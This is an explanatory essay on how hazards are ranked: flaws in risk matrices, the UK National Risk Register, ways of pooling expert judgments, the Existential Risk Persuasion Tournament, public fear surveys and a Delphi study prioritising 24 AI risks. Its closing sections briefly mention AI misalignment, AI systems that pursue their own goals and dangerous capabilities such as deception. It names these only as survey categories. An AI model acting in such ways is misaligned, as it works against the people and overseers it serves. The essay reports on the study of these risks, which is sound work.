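Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. According to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), they searched a database of technical papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped papers from before 2000, those that did not both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, and repeats of the same example, which left 30 papers.

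One flaw of risk matrices is that the ranking can depend on which end of the scale gets the high numbers. Some organisations use 5 for the worst band and treat a high product of likelihood and impact as urgent, while others use 1 for the worst band and treat a low product as urgent. Switching from one system to the other can reverse the order of two hazards. Suppose hazard X is in the highest likelihood band and the lowest impact band, and hazard Y is in the middle likelihood band and the second-lowest impact band. If 5 is worst, X scores 5 and Y scores 6, so Y is more urgent. If 1 is worst, X still scores 5 but Y scores 12, so X is more urgent.

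| Scale | X | Y | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is worst, high product is urgent | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Y |
| 1 is worst, low product is urgent | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | X |

The hazards and the bands are the same in both rows. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* covers a talk in which Bratvold gave a real case from drilling. With ascending scores, the matrix ranked "severe losses" (drilling fluid escaping into the rock) above a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas). Reversing the scores changed the order. Bratvold asked whether such a technique would survive in a court of law.

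Adding the band numbers would remove this flaw, because reversing both scales would then reverse the order of the sums. The second flaw would remain, because small changes in the band edges could still reorder hazards, as they do for A and B. Bratvold said that none of the relevant standards bodies had addressed this.

The three also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, according to JPT, the society's journal. This is a notable gap because whole industries rely on matrices, and it means the case for them rests mainly on users' experience. The gap is not evidence that matrices make decisions worse.

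### How people read matrices

A matrix may also mislead readers who misunderstand its scales. If each likelihood band is five times the previous one, moving from band 4 to 5 changes the likelihood much more than moving from band 1 to 2, but the labels make the steps look equal. Experts make similar mistakes. In a survey of professional ecologists, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic.

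In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues mention that survey and report two online experiments of their own, with 2,699 participants in total. They modelled their matrices on the British register. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,426 people to one of four presentations of invented flood risks: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells got larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered eight simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required understanding the uneven scale, such as which risk a local government had reduced most.

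The matrices were not always better than the text. The clearest improvement in understanding came in the second experiment, from labelling the bands with numbers that grew by the same factor as the quantities, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5. Drawing cells that grew in size helped less, and mainly in comparison with text. The British government's 2023 and 2025 registers used growing cells, the change with weaker evidence, but kept the labels 1 to 5.

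None of the designs changed people's tendency to reduce a risk's impact rather than its likelihood. When each band on both axes is five times the one below it, moving down one band on either axis reduces expected harm by about the same amount. The preference is therefore about values, and labelling the axes differently would not necessarily change it.

Colours cause a different error. In studies described in a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on risk communication, Sutherland and Protopopescu found that people preferred reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another. This preference was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work. Suppose the colour changes at a likelihood of 1%. Cutting one risk from 1.1% to 0.9% changes its colour, while cutting another from 4.9% to 1.1% does not, although the second cut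 prevents far more harm if the impacts are similar. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

### Why organisations still use matrices

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but argue that ranking is not a matrix's main purpose. Talbot thinks matrices prompt useful discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. They also keep a workshop focused, help people set priorities somewhat more consistently, and present complicated information compactly. A workshop can place dozens of hazards on a matrix in an afternoon, and the completed matrix records what the group believed.

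Talbot also criticises Cox's article for illustrating its argument with poorly defined consequences and hardly any descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would make raters more consistent, but they wouldn't help with hazards A and B, whose likelihoods and numbers of deaths were already exact.

The critics disagree about the remedy. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox reached a milder conclusion, which Talbot quotes with approval, that people should use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

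The milder view seems right for a first discussion, when nobody has reliable numbers and a group only needs to decide which hazards deserve more work. A matrix is harder to defend as the final basis for spending money. Placing a hazard in the 1–5% band already requires a rough estimate of its probability. Writing "about 2%, perhaps 0.5% to 6%" takes little more effort and keeps information that is lost in the band.

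### How the UK register works

The UK government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It is the public version of a classified assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

For each risk, the department responsible writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding very unlikely extremes. An internal description of the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), calls for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario and lists a lack of evidence among the problems in assessing a risk. The likelihood on the matrix is the chance of that scenario, not the chance of any event of that kind. Choosing a milder scenario would therefore generally move the same hazard down and to the right, toward lower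 impact and higher likelihood.

Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets. They then score impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the environment and international order. They combine the seven scores into one. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

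This combined score implies exchange rates between kinds of harm, just as the weights of a drug panel do. The lowest band covers 1–8 deaths or a cost of millions of pounds, and the fourth covers 201–1,000 deaths or a cost of billions. If equal scores mean equal harm, the middle of the lowest band implies about £1 million per death, and the middle of the fourth about £7 million. The rate changes because the money bands grow tenfold at each step and the death bands fivefold. The government may well not have intended this change, and readers have to work out the rates themselves.

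Risks with the same yearly likelihood can also fall in different bands, although the UK government wrote in 2025 that the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison". The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 3% chance of happening within two years would be in band 3. A flood with the same yearly likelihood would have about a 7% chance over five years and would be in band 4.

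The government records uncertainty by giving each score in the 2025 edition a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that might change the result. On the page for an individual risk, lines around its dot show how far away the true position might be. But the main matrix, where readers compare risks, shows only numbers in cells. Some numbers stand for groups of sensitive risks, and officials place each group at the average of its members' scores. A group with one catastrophic risk and one minor one would therefore appear as moderate.

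Large revisions show why the ranges matter. In 2025 the UK government placed the failure of water infrastructure in the lowest impact band. In 2026 it moved this risk to the highest band, because further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services. On the scale for deaths, the lowest band means fewer than nine and the highest means more than 1,000.

A future pandemic is also in the highest impact band, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year. Its position near the top right of the matrix is informative, but anyone deciding how much to spend on vaccines would want to know which end of that range is closer to the truth.

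### Where AI appears in the British documents

AI first appeared in the register in the 2023 edition, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. It was not placed on the matrix, which covers only acute risks, meaning separate events that may need an emergency response. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) listed AI as an example of a chronic risk, a continuous problem that wears down the economy, communities, way of life or security.

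The 2025 register kept this division and listed AI among the chronic risks under "Technology and Cybersecurity". That July, the UK government published a separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

The entry on AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. It also discusses possible futures, including an arms race between countries, and links AI to other risks. For example, criminals might use AI for more sophisticated cyber attacks, and someone might use it to design a biological weapon. The entry does not mention people losing control of an AI system. It also gives no likelihood band or impact score. Officials reviewed evidence, held workshops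 about the future and mapped how the risks affect one another, but did not estimate probabilities.

The government gives two reasons for treating chronic risks separately. The register is for people who plan for emergencies, whereas chronic risks mostly call for changes in policy. The government also considers probabilistic assessments less effective for chronic risks, because such risks are "systemic and enduring".

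Neither reason implies that a chronic risk is small. In 2023 the Cabinet Office put deaths from antimicrobial resistance in the United Kingdom at 7,600 a year. The highest impact band for acute risks begins at just over 1,000 deaths. If officials plotted a year of antimicrobial resistance as a single event, it would belong in the top right cell. We therefore can't infer from AI's absence from the matrix whether it is more or less dangerous than a flood.

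The second reason is convincing for gradual effects such as biased decisions or job losses, which have no start date and no single probability. It is less convincing for sudden events that an AI system might cause. Officials could describe such an event as a reasonable worst-case scenario, and they have placed other events with uncertain probabilities on the matrix, such as a pandemic from an unknown pathogen or a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

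In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He neither promised this nor ruled it out (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that AI is already treated as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios.

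The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk and requires departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen acute ones. For instance, AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and the new edition has more cyber scenarios. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among the additions, as well as a section on interference in democracy.

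This arrangement avoids counting the same cyber attack under both "cyber" and "AI", but it also means that nobody can read AI's contribution from the matrix. To measure that contribution, officials would have to estimate each risk with and without AI and publish the difference. The bands could still hide a large effect. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 20%, the attack would stay in the 5–25% band and its position on the matrix would not change.

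## Whose judgments go into a ranking

Rankings of the same hazards can differ because different people took part or because the organisers combined their answers differently. The European drug panel, which met in person, ranked alcohol first, while the 101 German addiction specialists, who filled in questionnaires, ranked it fourth.

### Three ways to pool judgments

Most drug panels met and talked until they agreed. Discussion corrects misunderstandings quickly. If one member is scoring deaths per user and another is scoring total deaths, they will probably notice the difference as soon as they explain their scores.

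But people in a room also influence one another for reasons unrelated to evidence. The first or most senior speaker can set the number that everyone else adjusts from, and members who think nobody shares their view may keep quiet. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People almost never get this wrong on their own, but about 37% of their answers matched the actors'. Drug harms are much harder to judge than lines, so panel members have more reason to defer. Sometimes they are right to, because a toxicologist does know more about lethal doses, but the agreed score hides any disagreement either way.

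In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds instead of meeting. Dalkey and Helmer described an early one in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers, after five rounds, ranged from 167 to 360.

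When answers are anonymous, senior members find it harder to dominate, and everyone can change their mind with less embarrassment. Members still see where the majority lies, though, and may move towards it to avoid defending an unusual answer. A narrower range of answers in later rounds could therefore reflect better information or social pressure. Organisers can at least keep the disagreement visible by publishing the spread of answers in every round.

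With plain averaging, the judges never see one another's answers. Nobody can dominate and there is no majority to follow, and the organisers can publish every estimate. However, nobody corrects a judge who has misread the question, and judges who have read the same articles may still make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of *n* judges is

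σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

Suppose the standard deviation of each judge's error, σ, is 10 points. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 judges' scores reduces it to 2 points. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.3, it falls only to 5.7 points, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave about 5.5. Choosing judges who think differently can therefore reduce the error more than increasing their number.

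The choice of average also matters, especially for rare catastrophes, where estimates vary enormously. In this invented example, five judges estimate the probability of each of two disasters.

| Disaster | The five estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 40% | 9.3% | 1% |
| Q | 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3.4% | 3% |

P ranks first by the mean and Q by the median. Most of P's mean comes from one worried judge, but P's median would be the same if that judge had said 6%. Neither average is always right. If the judge knows something the others don't, using the median discards the most important answer.

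*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 published estimates of the likelihood of disasters that could end civilisation or humanity. Beard and colleagues found no single best method but recommended wider use of Delphi studies and other structured ways of questioning experts. In one common design, similar to that of the 2007 British drug panel, experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them alone, and the organisers average the results. The experts get most of the benefit of discussion without having to agree. Beard and colleagues also complained that researchers who study such disasters often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

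### Which experts take part

No method of pooling answers can correct for experts who never took part. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 100 put the chance of a disaster at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. The average is 2.9%. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second answer a survey, it gets 50 answers of 20% and 90 of 1%. Their average is 7.8%, more than twice the average for the whole field, even though everyone answered honestly.

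People's views about a risk can affect what they work on long before anyone surveys them. People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to study that danger, and people who think the idea is silly usually work on something else. But engineers who consider a technology too dangerous may leave the industry, so a survey of those who remain would understate the field's concern.

Scores for different hazards are hard to compare when specialists rate only their own field. If AI researchers give AI 12% and nuclear specialists give nuclear war 8%, AI may rank higher because it is more dangerous or because AI researchers are more pessimistic. Organisers could check this by having both groups rate both hazards, along with a few familiar ones. The AI researchers would then be judging nuclear war outside their expertise, but the ratings would reveal whether either group generally gives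 higher or lower numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, comparing experts with skilled forecasters. The 169 participants were 89 experts, mainly on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

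Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. They awarded prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

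The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20% and the median superforecaster at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), gives separate figures for each cause, and the expert figures come from specialists in the relevant field.

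| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The choice of judges changes the ranking. The experts gave AI the highest chance of causing a catastrophe, while the superforecasters gave nuclear war the highest chance, almost twice what they gave AI. Both groups rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, but they disagreed about the second most likely.

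The experts gave higher probabilities for all three causes, so the gap is not just a dispute about AI. Part of it may come from differences in prior beliefs. Beard and colleagues note that where evidence is sparse, an estimate depends heavily on what the judge believed before looking at it. Suppose one forecaster starts with odds of disaster of 1 to 1,000 because humanity has survived so far, and another starts with 1 to 10 because a new technology might break that pattern. If both then see the same evidence and agree that it triples the odds, the first arrives at a probability of 0.3% and the second at 23%.

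Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. This suggests that the two sides did not disagree simply because one had not heard the other's arguments, although some participants may not have tried very hard to change their minds.

Selection affected both groups. The organisers recruited experts through universities, companies and organisations that work on catastrophic risk, and by advertising on blogs and social media. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and economics whose answers were known within a year or so. That record is good evidence that they are careful with probabilities, but weaker evidence that they can forecast events without precedent.

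When the organisers later recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI, the gap was wider still. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the groups were chosen for their opposing views, these figures don't estimate what specialists in general believe.

### Which group forecast better

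By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, but their mistakes differed by subject.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, while the experts had given 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

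The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

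Specialists may expect too much of their own technology, and in AI this may have happened to bring them closer to the truth. The climate results fit this explanation. Four AI tests are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because faster general progress would raise all four scores together. Still, expecting AI to advance slowly was a reason to give AI catastrophe a low probability, and that reason is now much weaker. None of the 38 answers settles the separate question of how likely a very capable system is to kill people.

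Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would change little in this case, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risks. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

The results support averaging more clearly than they support either group. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended past trends. Such rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or rare events. They would be of little use for forecasting a disaster that has never happened before.

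### How the public perceives risk

Experts and superforecasters are a tiny part of the people who bear these risks. In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues began to study how everyone else ranks hazards. They had people rate many hazards on many qualities and then looked for patterns in the ratings, a method they called the psychometric approach.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how soon the harm appears and whether it kills many people at once. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so two combined factors could summarise most of the differences between hazards.

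Slovic described the factors in *Perception of Risk* (1987), using a larger set of 81 hazards and 18 qualities. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both factors and bicycles low on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

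Experts ranked the 30 hazards of the first study quite differently. The table shows some of the ranks, with 1 for the riskiest.

| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Alcohol | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

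All three groups put smoking and alcohol near the top. League members and experts disagreed most about nuclear power.

### Error or different values

One explanation is that the public misjudges how many people each risk kills. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Their participants thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many. News coverage probably contributes to these errors, because a tornado gets more attention than a death from diabetes. On this view, the government should follow the experts and try to correct the public's estimates.

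The other explanation is that people care about things that death counts omit. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) offers good evidence for this. League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, yet rated it the riskiest of the 30 hazards, so a belief that it killed many people every year can't explain their rating. Fairness, consent and the fear of a single huge accident are reasonable concerns that annual death counts leave out.

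But dread also depends on factual beliefs. Almost 40% of the respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. Someone may accept that it is reasonable to fear large disasters and still think this estimate was far too high. Asking people only "how risky is this?" mixes how many deaths they expect with how much they mind them. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask how many deaths people expect in normal and disastrous years, and then how much they mind each kind.

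The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups, but that may only mean that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. The expert group had just 15 members, who were specialists in risk and not in each of the 30 hazards. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little firm evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public.

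For AI, the two explanations have different practical consequences. Better statistics should reduce people's concern if they overestimate how many deepfake frauds occur, but won't if they object to having no say in how companies use AI. A ranking by deaths would also leave out that objection.

### AI in a survey of American fears

Chapman University in California asks American adults every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. It ranks the fears by the percentage who answer "afraid" or "very afraid" (*What are Americans really afraid of?*, 2025). In April 2026, 1,221 adults answered the latest survey online, according to *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026) on the Japanese website カラパイア. Chapman published the results on 20 October, with two fears about AI in the top ten. The 2025 figures below come from Chapman's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low*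 (2025).

| Rank in 2026 | Fear | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | The US in another world war | 58.0% | 55.3% |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% | – |
| 4 | A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| 5 | A loved one dying | 50.6% | 55.3% |
| 6 | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% | 58.2% |
| 7 | AI hurting the economy | 49.7% | – |
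| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% | 52.3% |
| 10 | A terrorist attack | 47.3% | 49.9% |

AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, as news reports emphasised, but this is weak evidence that fear of AI rose. Ayhan reports in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* that the researchers added separate questions about the harms of AI only in 2026. An older item, AI replacing people at work, came 17th in 2025. In 2026 it was in the top 25 but still outside the top ten, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Most of the other leading fears fell, and AI harming politics, with 51.9%, would have come 13th on the 2025 list.

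The exact ranks mean little, because a sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the shares of people who fear AI harming politics and who fear a loved one falling ill differ by 0.1 points, or about one respondent. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, nevertheless treats AI as the greater fear. The percentages also measure how many people are afraid, not how strongly, so a mother who is terrified that her child will fall ill and mildly afraid of AI is counted once under each fear.

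AI's place in a ranking can depend heavily on the question asked. In 2026, Ipsos asked Americans which of a list of apocalyptic events worried them most, and only 2% chose killer robots. Economic collapse came first, followed by a third world war. Yet Tangermann reports that in a Politico poll that September, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These results are compatible, because a person can consider an AI disaster quite possible and still worry more about a war.

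People who use AI are less afraid of it. In the Chapman survey, 46% of those who use AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it. The survey can't show whether using AI reduces fear or fearful people avoid AI.

These percentages show how many people fear each event, not how much harm it would do. More people fear another world war, which may never happen, than fear losing someone they love, which almost everyone will. A government could use the list to learn what voters want it to discuss, but not to work out where money would prevent the most deaths.

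### AI in the World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and other organisations for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (January 2026). They estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. For 2026 itself, they instead chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis.

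| Period | Question | Rank of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Choose one risk | 8 |
| Next two years | Rate the severity of every risk | 30 |
| Next ten years | Rate the severity of every risk | 5 |

The rankings place AI among the leading dangers for 2026, almost last of 33 for 2028 and among the leaders again for 2036, which would be an odd course for the danger itself to take. The change of question probably explains much of the first drop. For 2026, each respondent had one vote, and AI came eighth with only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people. A small group of very worried people can lift a risk in that kind of vote, but has much less effect on an average rating.

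The rise from 30th to fifth is better evidence that respondents expect AI to become more harmful, because both ranks come from answers to the same question. No other risk climbed as many places between the two periods. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw the harms of AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth and eighth. A respondent who worried about AI-made fake videos could reasonably have put that worry under misinformation and given AI itself a low score.

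Ratings of severity are closer to a measure of harm than ratings of fear are. But "likely impact" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have rated how bad a risk would be if it happened, while others may have lowered their rating for risks they thought improbable. The scale from 1 to 7 also isn't tied to a number of deaths or dollars, so a banker's 6 and an epidemiologist's 6 may refer to quite different amounts of damage. The two-year forecasts can be reviewed in 2028, but without an agreed measure of severity, nobody will be able to say whether 30th place was right.

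## How AI risks have been ranked against one another

The World Economic Forum's respondents rated AI as a single risk, on a scale not tied to any amount of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead divided AI into 24 risks and gave raters a table that linked each level of severity to amounts such as deaths and dollars. Its Delphi study included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025.

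### The Delphi study

The 24 risks come from a catalogue that Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, and others compiled from 74 earlier lists. The risks range from scams and biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

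Saeri and colleagues calculated two averages for each risk. The first is the average number of points experts put on "catastrophic", which gives the chance of a catastrophe. The second is mean severity, which runs from 1 (all points on "negligible") to 5 (all points on "catastrophic"). An expert who put 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would give a mean severity of 3.5.

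These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
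| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and inequality were each at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and no risk fell below 5%.

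These chances can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap and share causes. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues point out that nobody estimated the joint probability.

### Which places cannot be told apart

The order of the top five by mean severity is almost meaningless. Only 0.05 separates first place from fifth, and that gap would close if the average expert moved 5 of the 100 points up one level for the fifth-placed risk. Chance differences in who took part could easily have produced a gap that size. For example, the interval for dangerous capabilities extends almost five points either side of 21.5%, and moving five points between "severe" and "catastrophic" would change the mean by 0.05.

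The chance of catastrophe separates the risks a little better. It is 0.5 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities than for weapons and cyberattacks, but the widths of the two intervals imply a standard error of about 4 points for that difference, if the two groups of raters were independent. Power centralisation and competitive dynamics are also too close to these two to separate. Only false information is clearly lower than dangerous capabilities, by 8.7 points with a standard error of about 3.4. It is probably also lower than weapons and cyberattacks.

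False information is also in the top five only when the risks are ranked by mean severity. AI misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones, had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure had about 14%. False information therefore ranks seventh at best by chance of catastrophe. Yet MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* tells business readers that the experts considered the five risks in the table "the most likely to produce the most severe harms".

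The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, also misdescribes the percentages, presenting them as the share of experts who "chose" catastrophic. The 21.5% figure is an average number of points. It could mean that every expert put the chance of catastrophe near 21.5%, or that about a fifth of them were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were.

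Mean severity also treats the five levels as equally far apart, the usual problem with averaging ordinal scores. Suppose risk A is certain to kill between 1 and 99 people, which scores 3 ("substantial") on the study's scale. Risk B has a 40% chance of killing more than a million people and otherwise does no harm, so its mean severity is 2.6. A ranks above B, although B's expected death toll is more than 400,000.

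### What counts as a catastrophe

The experts used a severity rubric, a table that defines each level of severity for ten kinds of harm, including the four below. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, and by the researcher Simon Mylius.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
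|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
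| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy | Total surveillance state |

The threshold for a catastrophe is much higher for deaths than for financial losses. Governments often use a "value of a statistical life", the amount they consider worth spending to prevent one death, which is roughly $10 million in the United States. At that rate, the threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, would be "catastrophic", but an event that killed 900,000 people would only be "severe".

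A lower value of life would narrow the gap, but the two thresholds match only if each death is valued at $100,000. At the boundary between "substantial" and "severe", the same rubric implies a value of about $1 million per death. The implied value of a death therefore falls as the harm gets larger, whereas in the British risk register it rises.

To combine the ten kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied to any of them, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A risk therefore counted as catastrophic if it crossed any one of the ten thresholds, and for many AI risks the financial threshold is probably the easiest to cross. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks covers catastrophic harm of any of the ten kinds, so it should not be read as the chance of a million deaths.

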